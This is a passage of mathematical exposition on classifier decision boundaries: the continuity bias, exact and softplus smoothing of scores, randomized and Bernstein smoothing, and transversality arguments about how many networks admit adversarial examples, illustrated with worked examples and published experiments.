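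The joining problem is much easier for real scores. If the local classifiers agree on the labels wherever they overlap, every ratio h_k/h_l is positive off the boundary. If the ratios also have positive continuous values on the boundary, as the division problem requires, one can take logarithms, solve the subtraction problem and exponentiate. Holes matter for complex scores because the phase of a nonzero complex number is only defined up to full turns, so there is no single continuous logarithm for all nonzero complex numbers.

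Division isn't necessary here. If several local scores are positive at an input, so is any weighted average of them, and the same holds for negative scores, so averaging keeps the boundary. In a May 2025 revision of their paper, Barati and colleagues accept that averaging may be sound for regression, where the task is to predict a number, but their claim that classification is "decisively different" is wrong for two-label classifiers that agree where they overlap. Averaging failed for x and −x because those two scores give opposite labels to every input except zero.

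The cut ring is still an obstruction for real scores, but it also rules out discontinuous classifiers. A walk around the ring crosses the cut once, so if the label changed only there, it would be different on return to the starting point. No two-label classifier can therefore have this boundary, even one that switches between local classifiers.

Holes in the data do not change the conclusion. The full space of MNIST images is a cube, which is convex and has no holes. The images that people would recognise as digits may well form a set with holes, but by the Tietze extension theorem, any continuous score on a closed subset of the cube extends to a continuous score on the whole cube. Holes might still make a classifier harder to learn or require a larger network, which the theorem does not address.

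### A bias that is the same for every boundary

Barati and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show that real image problems have unrepresentable boundaries, and they propose an experiment to look for some. The experiment concerns the "continuity bias" of a target classifier. Each continuous score has a largest loss at any input, and the continuity bias is the lowest value that this largest loss can reach or approach across all continuous scores.

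Suppose that the domain is connected and contains two labels. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the smallest worst-case loss a continuous score can have is then log 2, or about 0.69. A score h has loss log(1 + e^(−th)) at an input with correct label t = ±1, which is log 2 when h is zero and more when h has the wrong sign. By the crossing argument, a continuous score that has the right sign at one input of each label is zero somewhere in the domain. Any other score is zero or has the wrong sign at every input of one label. Every continuous score therefore has a loss of at least log 2 somewhere, and the score that is zero everywhere never has a higher loss.

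The continuity bias is therefore log 2 for every two-label problem on a connected domain, however complicated the boundary is. A constant score that favors neither label is optimal by this measure. The bias mostly depends on whether the classes touch. If they are a positive distance apart, with no inputs between them, it is zero, because we can multiply the distance score from the previous section by an arbitrarily large constant.

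### The experiments on small greyscale images

In their experiments, Barati and colleagues estimated the average loss of trained networks on batches of images, which is different from the formal bias. They used MNIST and three datasets in the same format, namely Fashion-MNIST (clothing), Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) and the digits of EMNIST. They planned to find two non-overlapping groups of inputs, train one classifier on each, and compare the pair with a single classifier trained on both groups.

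The first group was natural images. To obtain the second, they trained a holomorphic classifier on natural images and then attacked it with projected gradient descent, which keeps the change within a limit, here 0.3 per pixel. The classifier used wave-like functions of nearby pixels and had an extra class with a constant score and no training examples. Training pushed natural images to score above that constant, and an input counted as suspicious if its score in every other class failed to exceed it.

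When the attacker knew about the additional class, 91% of the MNIST inputs the detector flagged as suspicious were adversarial (its precision), but it caught only 41% of the adversarial examples (its recall). On Fashion-MNIST, precision was 93% and recall was 46%. Results were almost the same when the attacker did not know about the class. The high precision supports the premise that the two groups barely overlap. The low recall means that the second group, the flagged adversarial examples, leaves out more than half of the successful attacks.

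The table gives the accuracy of three holomorphic classifiers on unseen images from each group.

| Training data | MNIST, natural | MNIST, flagged | Fashion-MNIST, natural | Fashion-MNIST, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 89.0% | 0.0% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| Flagged adversarial examples | 30.2% | 90.0% | 36.1% | 75.2% |
| Both | 88.6% | 88.0% | 72.8% | 74.1% |

A pair that switches between the first two classifiers beats the single classifier in every column, as Barati and colleagues predicted, but the margins are small, at 0.4 and 2.0 percentage points on MNIST and 2.7 and 1.1 on Fashion-MNIST. (Their text gives the MNIST drops as 1% and 3%, which fits the Fashion-MNIST columns better.) The pair also has twice as many parameters, and the comparison assumes that each input's group is always known. It seems more striking that one continuous classifier did nearly as well on both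 groups at once, although nobody generated new attacks against it.

The specialist classifier for flagged examples also worked against some attacks that were not used in its training. On MNIST, it correctly labelled 79% to 86% of the detected examples from three gradient-based attacks, but only 51% from the Square attack, which uses random search. Barati and colleagues concede that an attacker with access to both classifiers and the switch could evade both.

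To measure the bias itself, they trained ordinary ReLU networks on two-label problems and measured how much the single network's loss exceeded the switching pair's. They repeated this 20 times per collection and divided the mean difference by its standard error. A result above 2.54 is significant at the 1% level. As a control, they trained networks to reproduce the output of a randomly generated ReLU network, which is continuous by construction.

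| Collection | Classification | Continuous control |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.77 | 2.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.21 | 1.41 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 5.60 | 1.69 |
| EMNIST digits | 7.61 | 2.43 |

All four classification results are far above the threshold, so the single networks did have a higher loss. The controls are less convincing. Under the experiment's rules, a positive bias in a control would undermine the conclusion. At the more common 5% level, the threshold is about 1.73, and the MNIST and EMNIST controls would both exceed it. Even at the 1% level, a result below the threshold doesn't show that the bias is zero, and the conclusion depends on the bias being zero. The control also changes the task from classification to regression, so a classification problem with a known continuous solution would be a closer comparison.

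Such a solution is known to exist for MNIST. The distance score's guaranteed radius around every training image is 0.37 per pixel, more than the attacker's limit of 0.3. Continuity therefore cannot force any error on the training images or their attacked versions. The single network's extra loss must have another cause, such as its size, its five passes through the training data, or poor generalisation to new images.

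The experiment failed at the first step on CIFAR-10, where the holomorphic classifier labelled only 25% of natural images correctly and the attack produced no adversarial examples against it. This left no second group to train on, so Barati and colleagues make no claim about CIFAR-10. They say that whether the best robust classifier is continuous will remain an open question until someone finds a proof.

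Their practical advice may still be good. They suggest mixture-of-experts networks, in which a gate assigns inputs to specialised sub-networks, and cite several reports that such networks can reduce the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But the benefit need not come from discontinuity. Some gates switch abruptly, while others blend the experts' outputs using continuous weights. If the experts are also continuous, this blend is the same weighted average that solves the subtraction problem.

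## Can a continuous classifier be made smooth without changing its decisions?

Every continuous classifier has a smooth counterpart that assigns each input the same label as the original. The construction works for any number of classes, but the new score has zero gradient everywhere on the decision boundary. Replacing each ReLU in a network with softplus often avoids the zero gradient but moves the boundary slightly. Smoothing here means making the score differentiable, whereas Barati and colleagues use the word for joining several local classifiers into a continuous one.

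### Why kinks get in the way

Differential topology, which studies smooth surfaces and how they cross, relies on derivatives. One of its standard tools, the parametric transversality theorem, proves that a property holds for almost every choice of parameters, but it requires a function that is smooth in its inputs and parameters together. ReLU networks don't meet this requirement, so we can either smooth the network first or use non-smooth versions of the theorem, which *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (2020) develops for ReLU networks.

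Measuring curvature requires second derivatives. The boundary of a ReLU network typically consists of flat pieces, so its curvature is zero on each piece and undefined at the folds between them. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, therefore measured curvature in networks that use the ELU activation instead, which returns t when t is positive and eᵗ − 1 otherwise. They call the ELU twice differentiable, but its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at t = 0, so these networks are not strictly smooth either.

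### The exact construction

Let h be a continuous score for two classes and T its tie set, the inputs where h is zero. T is closed, meaning it contains all its limit points, because h is continuous. The construction needs a smooth function g that is zero exactly on T and positive everywhere else. Hassler Whitney proved that every closed set has such a function, and *Smooth positive extensions and nonlinear programming* (Waite, 1994) states the theorem in this form.

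The proof builds g from bump functions, which are smooth, positive inside some ball and zero outside it. For the unit ball, one example is the function equal to exp(1/(|x|² − 1)) inside the ball and zero outside. A countable collection of balls covers everything outside T without touching T. The function g is the sum of one bump for each ball, multiplied by positive weights that shrink along the sequence. It is positive outside T and zero on T. It is also smooth if the weights shrink fast enough, by a lemma in *Bump functions* (2025).

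The new score H keeps the old label and replaces the size of the score:

H(x) = sign(h(x)) · exp(−1/g(x)) outside T, and H(x) = 0 on T.

The exponential is always positive, so H has the same sign as h everywhere and the same ties. Any rule for labelling ties therefore gives the same labels for H as for h.

To see why H is smooth, let η(t) equal exp(−1/t) when t is positive and 0 otherwise. As t decreases to 0, η(t) approaches zero faster than any power of t. For example, η(0.1) is about 0.000045 and η(0.01) is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. As a result, η is smooth even at t = 0, where all its derivatives are zero.

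Near any point outside T, the sign of h is constant, so H is either η(g) or −η(g), and both are smooth. On T, every derivative of η(g) is zero, because by the chain rule it is a sum of terms that each contain a derivative of η at 0, and those are all zero. The change of sign creates no kink in H. At a point of T, the difference quotient of H in any direction has the same absolute value as that of η(g), which tends to zero, so the slope of H exists and is zero. The same argument applies to each higher derivative in turn.

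The exponential is needed if g is not flat enough. For example, on the real line with h(x) = x and g(x) = x², the simpler product sign(x) · x² has slope 2|x|, which has a kink at 0, so the product is not smooth. If g is built from bumps, the exponential is unnecessary because every derivative of every bump is zero on T.

### Several classes, and an explicit formula for ReLU networks

With more than two classes, let C_k be the set of inputs where class k has the top score, alone or tied. Each C_k is closed, so Whitney's theorem gives a smooth function g_k that is zero exactly on C_k and positive elsewhere. The new score for class k is −g_k. At every input, the classes that had the top score now score 0 and all others score below 0. The new classifier therefore has the same winners and the same ties, including ties between three or more classes.

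For a ReLU network, g_k has a finite formula instead of an infinite sum of bumps. Each C_k is a finite union of flat-sided pieces, and each piece is the set where certain affine functions q₁, q₂, ... are all zero or less. The sum η(q₁) + η(q₂) + ... is smooth and is zero exactly on that piece. Multiplying the sums for all the pieces gives g_k. The number of pieces can be enormous for a large network.

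For example, the square from the first section has score |x₁| + |x₂| − 1. Let s range over the four values x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, −x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂. The new score is the sum of the four values η(s − 1) minus the product of the four values η(1 − s). Inside the square, all four values of s are below 1, so the sum is zero and the product is positive. Outside, at least one is above 1, so the sum is positive and the product is zero. On the boundary, the largest is exactly 1, so both are zero.

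| Input | Original score | New score | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | −0.018 | 0.71 |
| (0.45, 0.45) | −0.1 | −0.0000036 | 0.071 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.74 | 1 |

### The gradient vanishes on the boundary

The functions g and g_k are never negative, so they are at a minimum wherever they are zero, and a smooth function has zero gradient at a minimum. In both versions of the construction, the gradient of the new score (or of the difference between two leading scores) is therefore zero everywhere on the boundary. This means the boundary is never regular in the sense of the first section, even if it is a smooth surface.

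For the square, no smooth score could do better at the corners, because a nonzero gradient would make the boundary a smooth surface there.

If the boundary is smooth, the loss is avoidable. For example, |x| − 1 has a kink at the origin, but the first section's score |x|² − 1 makes the same decisions, has no kink, and has a regular boundary. More generally, if the boundary is a smooth surface with different labels on its two sides, the signed distance to it is smooth nearby, so one can use that distance near the boundary and blend it into a constant, 1 or −1, further away. The exact construction is useful because it works for a boundary of any shape, even the Koch snowflake, a fractal curve with no tangent anywhere. So one can infer almost nothing about the shape of a boundary from knowing that its score is smooth.

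Because the gradient vanishes on the boundary, the new score can't be used in some curvature formulas, and it makes the Lipschitz bound from the first section nearly useless. Paiton and colleagues calculate curvature by dividing second derivatives of the score difference by the length of its gradient. With the exact construction, both are zero on the boundary, so the formula gives 0/0. For the Lipschitz bound, consider the square's score at (0.45, 0.45). The original score guarantees that the boundary is at least 0.071 away, which is the true distance. The new score guarantees less than 0.000005 for the same boundary. Shifting the decision threshold slightly can make the boundary regular, but it changes some labels.

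The formula also has a numerical problem. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, exp(−1/g) rounds to zero when g is below about 0.0013, so a computer would compute ties in a band around the boundary where the exact formula gives a definite label.

### Replacing ReLU with softplus

A more practical method replaces each ReLU in a trained network with

softplus_β(t) = log(1 + exp(βt)) / β,

where β sets how closely the curve follows the ReLU. Softplus is always slightly larger than the ReLU. The difference is log(1 + exp(−β|t|))/β, which is greatest at the kink, where it equals (log 2)/β, and shrinks exponentially on either side.

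A larger β makes the approximation more accurate but the bend sharper. According to *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), the slope of softplus with β = 1 lies between 0 and 1, and its second derivative is at most 1/4. For general β, the second derivative is at most β/4, which is 250 when β = 1,000.

Suppose a network has one hidden layer, so that its score is a constant plus a weighted sum of ReLUs. Each ReLU changes by between 0 and (log 2)/β, and the output weights multiply these changes. If the absolute values of the output weights add up to 50 and β = 1,000, the score changes by at most

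50 × 0.693 / 1,000 ≈ 0.035.

A label can therefore change only where |h| is at most 0.035. If the positive and negative weights each contribute 25, the limit falls to about 0.017, because the positive weights can only raise the score and the negative ones can only lower it.

On a finite set of inputs without ties, a large enough β preserves every label. For example, if the smallest |h| among the test images is 0.001, any β above about 34,700 is enough for this network. This guarantee does not cover inputs between the test images. A score below 0.035 also does not always mean that the boundary is close, since the score may be almost flat over a wide area.

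Errors accumulate in deeper networks because later weights multiply the errors of earlier layers. *Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees* (2023) bounds the accumulated error by induction over the layers, and the same argument works for weights of either sign if we use their absolute values. Suppose a network has three hidden layers, and the absolute weights into each unit of the second and third add up to 10. The error per unit is then at most (log 2)/β after the first layer, 11 times that after the second and 111 times that after the third. With the same output weights and β = 1,000, the limit on the score error is 3.8 instead of 0.035. This is the worst case, and the real error may be much smaller.

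Layers that take the maximum of several numbers also have kinks. The smooth function (1/β) log(exp(βx₁) + … + exp(βxₙ)), with β > 0, can replace the maximum of n numbers x₁, …, xₙ with an error of at most (log n)/β.

### What softplus does to the square

The square's network has four ReLUs with output weights of 1, so the error is at most 4(log 2)/β, or 0.28 when β = 10. The error reaches this limit at the origin, but it does not change the decision there because the score only rises from −1 to −0.72. At the corner (1, 0), the score rises from 0 to 0.14, so the boundary now crosses the axis at about 0.86. In the middle of each side, the boundary moves by only about 0.002.

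The new boundary is a square with rounded corners. The gradient of the new score is zero only at the origin, so this boundary is regular, unlike the boundary from the exact construction. But if β is too small, a whole region can vanish. At β = 2, the lowest score is 0.39, at the origin, so every input gets the outside label.

No softplus network reproduces the square exactly, whatever its size or value of β. Softplus networks are real analytic, meaning that near every point they equal a convergent power series. A real analytic function on a line can't be zero along a segment unless it is zero along the whole line. A score with the square's decisions must be zero along each side, so it must also be zero far outside the square, where the label is not a tie. *On the Topology of Neural Network Superlevel Sets* (2026) uses the same property to limit how complicated decision regions can be. In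 one dimension, an analytic score that isn't zero everywhere has only finitely many zeros on a bounded interval. The exact construction avoids this restriction because η is smooth but not analytic at zero.

Replacing ReLU with softplus is already common in research on explaining networks. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) does this to obtain the second derivatives that measure how pairs of input features interact. The paper's upper bound on the number of points where the method must evaluate derivatives grows with β² for a one-layer network, so a closer approximation may need much more computation. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) finds that gradient-based explanations of the original network closely match those of its softplus version when β is large.

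### Smoothing that changes decisions

Other methods called smoothing change labels on purpose, in exchange for a guarantee. In randomized smoothing, the new classifier picks the label that the original would most often give to the input plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The probability of each label under this noise is a smooth function of the input, even if the original classifier has no continuous score.

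Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, state the guarantee. If the most likely label has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no change with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

alters the smoothed label. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For a real network, nobody can calculate p_A and p_B exactly, so the method estimates them from many noisy copies of the input, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

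For the classifier whose boundary is the unit circle, smoothing with σ = 0.5 shrinks the boundary to a circle of radius about 0.86. At the origin, the noisy input stays inside the unit circle with probability 0.865, which gives R = 0.55 and so proves that the smoothed boundary is at least 0.55 away. Accepting a changed boundary in return for this guarantee makes little sense for a circle, whose distance is easy to calculate, but is often worthwhile for a network whose boundary distance is unknown. If σ is above 0.85, the inner region disappears.

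*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) studies this shrinking of bounded decision regions. The effect is much stronger in high dimensions, because noise in many coordinates adds up to a long displacement. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a ball of radius 1 disappears once σ exceeds about 0.018.

Training can adapt the original classifier to the noise. Salman and colleagues trained the original classifier on adversarial examples for its smoothed version. They could then certify correct labels for 58% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.5, compared with 43% for the best earlier version of the method. Extra training data raised this to 63%. These were records in 2019.

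Bernstein polynomials can smooth a classifier's score without random noise. For a score f on the interval from 0 to 1, the method evaluates f at the points 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1 and averages the results using binomial probabilities that depend on x. The average is a polynomial in x, so it is smooth, and it approaches a continuous f uniformly as n grows. When n is small, the smoothing can erase a decision region. The score |x − 0.5| − 0.1 is negative between 0.4 and 0.6, but its Bernstein polynomial with n = 2 is positive everywhere. With n = 100, the negative region has almost its original width.

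Kao, Ko and Lu (2020) applied Bernstein polynomial approximation to image classifiers in *Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation*. The number of evaluations grows as nᵈ for a polynomial of degree n in each of d inputs, which is impractical for raw pixels. They therefore compress each image to a few features, typically three to six, and smooth only the last stage. The compression uses ReLUs, so the complete classifier still has kinks as a function of the image.

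Kao and colleagues find a safe radius by searching numerically for a boundary point near the image's features. The compression stage has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a safe distance between features is also safe between images. But the search may miss the nearest boundary point, which would make the reported radius too large, so the guarantee is weaker than the word "certified" suggests. Kao and colleagues say that attacking the smoothed classifier is no harder than attacking the original, and they do not present the method as a defence.

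Some training methods smooth the boundary itself, not only the score. According to a talk abstract published by the Canadian Mathematical Society, an idealised form of adversarial training leads to a boundary with continuous second derivatives if the data have a continuous and bounded density. Such training would therefore remove the corners of a square boundary.

### Identical decisions and identical adversarial examples

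A classifier's adversarial examples depend only on the labels it assigns, so two classifiers that agree on every input have the same adversarial examples at the same distances, and the same accuracy under a perfect attacker at every perturbation size ε. Smoothing a classifier without changing its decisions therefore can't defend it against adversarial examples.

Smoothing a classifier without changing its decisions may look like a defence, because many attacks follow the gradient. A theorem in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) shows how misleading gradients can be. It applies to any two-label classifier and any unrelated function *g* that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable. Another classifier assigns the same labels, but its score has the gradient of *g* everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin band around the decision boundary.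 The proof adds a constant to *g* where the label is positive and subtracts it where the label is negative. The score has to cross zero inside the band, so its gradient can't be chosen freely there.

For example, we can combine the score h(x) = x on the real line with the unrelated function sin(100x). The new score is 2 + sin(100x) on the positive side and −2 + sin(100x) on the negative side, with a steep bridge around zero. An attacker who starts at x = 1 and takes small steps downhill stops in the nearest dip, at most about 0.03 away. The boundary is still exactly 1 away, and any adversarial example for the original classifier also works against the new one.

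Black and colleagues were interested in explanations of a network's decisions, which often use gradients. Their theorem does not make the score smooth and covers only two labels, but its assumptions are otherwise close to those of the exact construction. If the unrelated function is smooth, the two results can be combined by using its shifted version away from the boundary, the exact construction's score near the boundary, and a smooth blend in between. Both scores have the correct sign, so the blend does too. The combined score is smooth everywhere, preserves the original decisions, and has arbitrary gradients outside a thin band around the boundary.

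*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes a simpler trick for several classes, which is to add the same function to every class's score. This changes each score's gradient but not the labels or the training loss. It can't remove kinks from the boundary, because the differences between scores stay the same.

For softplus replacement, the equivalence is only approximate. If the two networks' scores differ by at most 0.035, an adversarial example for the original network also fools the softplus version when its original score is more than 0.035 past zero. An example that only just crosses the original boundary may not fool the softplus version, and a new adversarial example may appear where the boundary has moved towards the data.

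Smoothing is useful in proofs because a statement that depends only on labels, such as one about the distance to the boundary or the number of holes in a region, holds for all continuous classifiers if it holds for all smooth ones. Smoothness alone cannot make a classifier robust, since every vulnerable continuous classifier has an equally vulnerable smooth counterpart. A proof of robustness has to limit the size of the derivatives relative to the score, as the Lipschitz bound does. Theorems that assume a regular boundary do not carry over to all continuous classifiers in this way, because the construction that preserves every decision makes the gradient zero on the boundary, where these theorems assume it is nonzero.

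## What does transversality say about how many networks can be attacked?

Transversality theorems show that almost every smooth network with a final bias has a regular decision boundary or none at all, and that this boundary almost never touches the data without crossing it. They do not show that almost every network can be attacked, because for a fixed input x and attack size ε, attackable networks and robust networks both occupy positive volume in parameter space.

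### Sard's theorem and the final bias

A critical point of a smooth score h is an input where the gradient is zero, and the value of h at such an input is a critical value. By Sard's theorem, the critical values of a smooth function have total length zero:

length of { h(x) : ∇h(x) = 0 } = 0.

This means intervals with an arbitrarily small total length can cover all the critical values, so a threshold drawn at random from an interval has probability zero of being one of them. The critical points themselves can fill a large region. For example, every input to a constant function is a critical point, but the function has only one critical value.

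The function |x|² has one critical point, the origin, and one critical value, 0. So the score |x|² − b has a regular boundary when b is positive, no boundary when b is negative, and a boundary that is not regular only when b = 0. A slight shift of the threshold can also repair the exact smoothing construction from the previous section. 0 is a critical value of that score, but by Sard's theorem almost every number near 0 is not.

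The theorem requires a real-valued score in d dimensions to have d continuous derivatives. Whitney showed in 1935 that one is not enough on the plane, by constructing a function with one continuous derivative that takes a whole interval of values along a curve of critical points.

Most networks add an adjustable constant, the final bias, to their output. Liu (2020), in *Geometry and Topology of Deep Neural Networks' Decision Boundaries*, includes such a constant in the formula for a two-class network. If b is the final bias and w stands for all the other parameters, the score is

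F(x, w, b) = h(x, w) + b.

For fixed w, the boundary is the set where h equals −b. By Sard's theorem, it is regular or empty for almost every b.

The parametric transversality theorem extends this to all the parameters at once. Let f be a smooth map from a space X to a space Y, and let Z be a smooth surface inside Y. The map is transverse to Z if, at every x that f sends into Z,

df(TₓX) + T_f(x)Z = T_f(x)Y.

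T denotes the directions available at a point. Under the condition, the directions in which f can move the output and the directions along Z must together produce every direction in Y. If Y is the real line and Z is the point 0, Z has no directions, so the condition requires f to have a nonzero gradient wherever f is zero. This is the definition of a regular boundary.

*On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* states the theorem for a family of maps F(x, s) with parameters s. If F is transverse to Z as a function of x and s together, then for almost every fixed s it is transverse to Z as a function of x alone. For the network, ∂F/∂b = 1 everywhere, so F satisfies this assumption however complicated h is. Therefore, almost every pair (w, b) gives a boundary that is regular or empty.

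A companion result, the map transversality theorem, shows that if f is transverse to Z, the inputs that f sends into Z form a surface with the same codimension as Z. When each class score has its own bias, the set of inputs where three classes tie has codimension 2 for almost every choice of biases, because the tie requires two score differences to be zero. In the plane, three decision regions then meet only at isolated points, and four never meet at a point.

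### A boundary that crosses itself

The words "almost every" matter even for very small networks. Liu argues that a decision curve cannot cross itself if the activation is strictly increasing, as softplus is. A network with four softplus units is a counterexample. Write σ for softplus and let

h(x) = σ(x₁) + σ(−x₁) − σ(x₂) − σ(−x₂).

The sum σ(t) + σ(−t) increases with |t|, so h is zero exactly where |x₁| = |x₂|. The boundary consists of two diagonal lines that cross at the origin, where the gradient of h is zero.

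Any nonzero final bias removes the crossing. A bias of 0.01 splits the cross into two separate curves that meet the x₂-axis at about 0.2 and −0.2. A small positive bias connects the positive region through the origin, while a small negative bias leaves it in two pieces.

The parametric theorem alone does not prove the statement by Burfitt and colleagues that trained smooth networks almost surely have boundaries of codimension 1, because training could move many starting points to the same exceptional parameters. For example, suppose the score is |x|² − b and the training loss is b²/2. Gradient descent with step size 1 replaces b with b − b = 0, the one exceptional value, so every run ends there. With step size 0.5, b halves at every step and never reaches 0 from a nonzero start. The statement therefore needs a condition that rules out cases like the first, though they seem unlikely in practice.

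### Where the boundary meets the data

Suppose the data lie on a smooth surface M of dimension m, called the data manifold. The score still changes at rate 1 with the final bias b at every point of M, so the same theorem applies to inputs restricted to M. For almost every b, the score changes at a nonzero rate in some direction along M wherever M meets the boundary. The intersection therefore has dimension m − 1 or is empty.

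For example, if images of digits lay on a 12-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, a typical boundary would meet it in an 11-dimensional surface or not at all. If M is instead a finite set of training images, its dimension m is 0 and the intersection would have dimension −1, so it is empty. A typical boundary therefore doesn't pass exactly through any training image, though it may pass extremely close to one.

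A line and a circle in the plane show the difference between crossing and touching. Let the data lie on the horizontal line x₂ = 1 and the boundary be the circle |x|² = b. They meet where x₁² = b − 1.

| b | Intersection with the data line |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | none |
| 1 | one point, (0, 1), where the circle touches the line |
| 1.01 | two points, at x₁ = ±0.1 |
| 2 | two points, at x₁ = ±1 |

At b = 1, an arbitrarily small change in b either removes the intersection or splits it in two, whereas at b = 2 a small change only moves the two crossing points. In general, the implicit function theorem guarantees that a clean crossing persists and moves smoothly when the parameters change slightly. A change of size δ in the final bias moves the crossing by about δ divided by the rate at which the score changes along the data. At (1, 1) that rate is 2, so raising b from 2 to 2.01 moves the point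 by about 0.005.

The words "or is empty" weaken the result considerably. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* follows the standard convention that the empty set can have any dimension, so a boundary that misses the data counts as transverse. If one class lies on a circle of radius 0.5 and the other on a circle of radius 2, every b between 0.25 and 4 puts the boundary between them. The boundary then meets no data, and it still meets none after a small enough change in b. If M is connected and contains points with both labels, the boundary must cross it, but the crossing argument shows this, not transversality.

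### What the published theorems count

Published transversality theorems for networks are about how many networks have folds and boundaries in general position, not how many can be attacked. *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024) includes such a theorem for ReLU networks. For a fixed architecture, all parameter settings outside a set of volume zero give a supertransversal network. Flat hyperplanes are in general position when any k of them that meet do so in codimension k, and supertransversality, informally, extends this condition to the bent folds of a deep ReLU network. The theorem does not involve an input x, an attack size or a change of label.

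The published counts of attackable networks come from probability instead. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, fix an input x and draw the weights at random. They allow any width and any locally Lipschitz activation, a class that includes both ReLU and softplus. Their attack takes one step along the gradient of the score, towards the other label:

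x′ = x − s · sign(f(x)) · ∇f(x), with s > 0.

They draw the weights at random and prove that an adversarial example lies in this direction with high probability, so "most" depends on the distribution of the weights. Daniely and Mehalel also draw weights at random in their theorem about most convolutional networks. Both results require estimates of how large the score is and how fast it changes, which transversality does not provide.

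### Counting the biases that make one input attackable

For a network with a final bias, the attackable share can be calculated directly. Fix an input x, an attack size ε and the other parameters w. Let h_min and h_max be the smallest and largest values of h(·, w) on the closed ball of radius ε around x.

If b > −h_min, the score h + b is positive on the whole ball, and if b < −h_max, it is negative on the whole ball. In both cases the network is robust at x. If b lies strictly between −h_max and −h_min, the ball contains inputs with positive scores and inputs with negative scores. One of those signs gives a different label from x, so x is attackable. The attackable biases therefore form an interval of length

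h_max − h_min ≤ 2Lε,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of h. The inequality holds because the score can rise by at most Lε from its value at x and fall by at most Lε. At the two endpoints the answer depends on how the classifier labels ties, but two points have no length.

Suppose the score is |x|² − b and the ball has radius ε = 0.1 around an input with |x| = 1. Points in the ball have lengths between 0.9 and 1.1, so their squared lengths lie between 0.81 and 1.21. The input is attackable when b is between these two numbers, an interval of length 0.40. If b is uniform between 0 and 2, this happens with probability 20%. The gradient has length at most 2.2 in the ball, so the general bound on the interval's length is 0.44.

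| Attack size ε | Attackable biases between 0 and 2 | Share attackable | Share with a regular boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9801 to 1.0201 | 2% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.49 to 1.69 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 2 | 87.5% | 100% |

The last column is 100% in every row because the only exception, b = 0, has probability zero. The attackable share also depends on the range of biases. If b is uniform between 0 and 20, the share at ε = 0.1 falls to 2%. It rises to 100% if b is uniform between 0.9 and 1.1. There is no uniform probability distribution over all real numbers, so "most networks" has no numerical meaning until someone chooses a distribution. With random weights, the share depends on the typical size of the score relative to its variation over the ball.

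One can also fix the network and count inputs. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, do this for paraphrases that flip the output of a financial sentiment classifier. For each text, they use a linear approximation to estimate the largest change in score that an attacker can cause per unit of budget, then divide the size of the score by that change. The text is attackable if the result is below the attacker's budget. For example, a score of 0.3 and a maximum change of 2 per unit give 0.15, so a budget of 0.2 is enough and a budget of 0.1 is not. The attackable share is then a probability over texts.

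In the circle example, the two ways of counting can give the same share. If b = 1 and x is uniform on the disc of radius √2, then |x|² is uniform between 0 and 2. An input is attackable within 0.1 when |x|² is between 0.81 and 1.21, which again has probability 20%. For other distributions of inputs or biases, the two shares can differ widely.

### Attackable and robust networks both form open sets

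A set of networks is open if, for every network in it, all small enough changes to the parameters give networks that are also in the set. Suppose a network gives x a positive score and some x′ within ε of x a negative score. Both scores depend continuously on the parameters, so neither sign changes if the parameters change little enough, and x′ is still an adversarial example. The networks that can be attacked in this strict sense therefore form an open set.

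Suppose a network has the same sign on the whole closed ball around x. The ball is closed and bounded, so |F| has a positive minimum on it. This minimum depends continuously on the parameters, so it stays positive after a small change to them. Networks that are robust with a strict margin therefore also form an open set.

If h is not constant on the ball, both sets are nonempty, because a bias inside the attackable interval gives an attackable network and a very large bias gives a robust one. A nonempty open set has positive volume, so neither property can hold for almost all networks. In the remaining networks, zero is exactly the largest or smallest score on the ball. Each w has only two such biases, so these networks have volume zero.

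Robust networks that also classify the data correctly, if any exist, form an open set for the same reason, so the argument is not limited to networks that are robust only because a huge bias gives every input under consideration the same label. For example, suppose one class is at the origin and the other lies on the circle of radius 2. The score |x|² − b labels both classes correctly, with a strict margin against changes of up to 0.1, for every b between 0.01 and 3.61.

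Training does not necessarily find such networks, a problem that *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) studies. The volume of a set of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how often training ends in that set.

Statements about attackable networks can sound alike while fixing different things:

| Statement | Networks for which it holds |
|---|---|
| For every ε, some input is attackable within ε | all that use both labels |
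| A given x is attackable within some ε | all that use both labels |
| A given x is attackable within a given ε | a set of positive volume, but not almost all |
| A given x is attackable within every ε | a set of volume zero |

The last two rows assume that the network has a final bias b and that its score is not constant near x. In the last row, x must lie exactly on the boundary, which happens only when b = −h(x, w). An argument that almost all networks can be attacked may be correct if the input or the attack size can depend on the network, but then it does not show that small attacks work on a given photograph.

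### "Open and dense" and "probability one"

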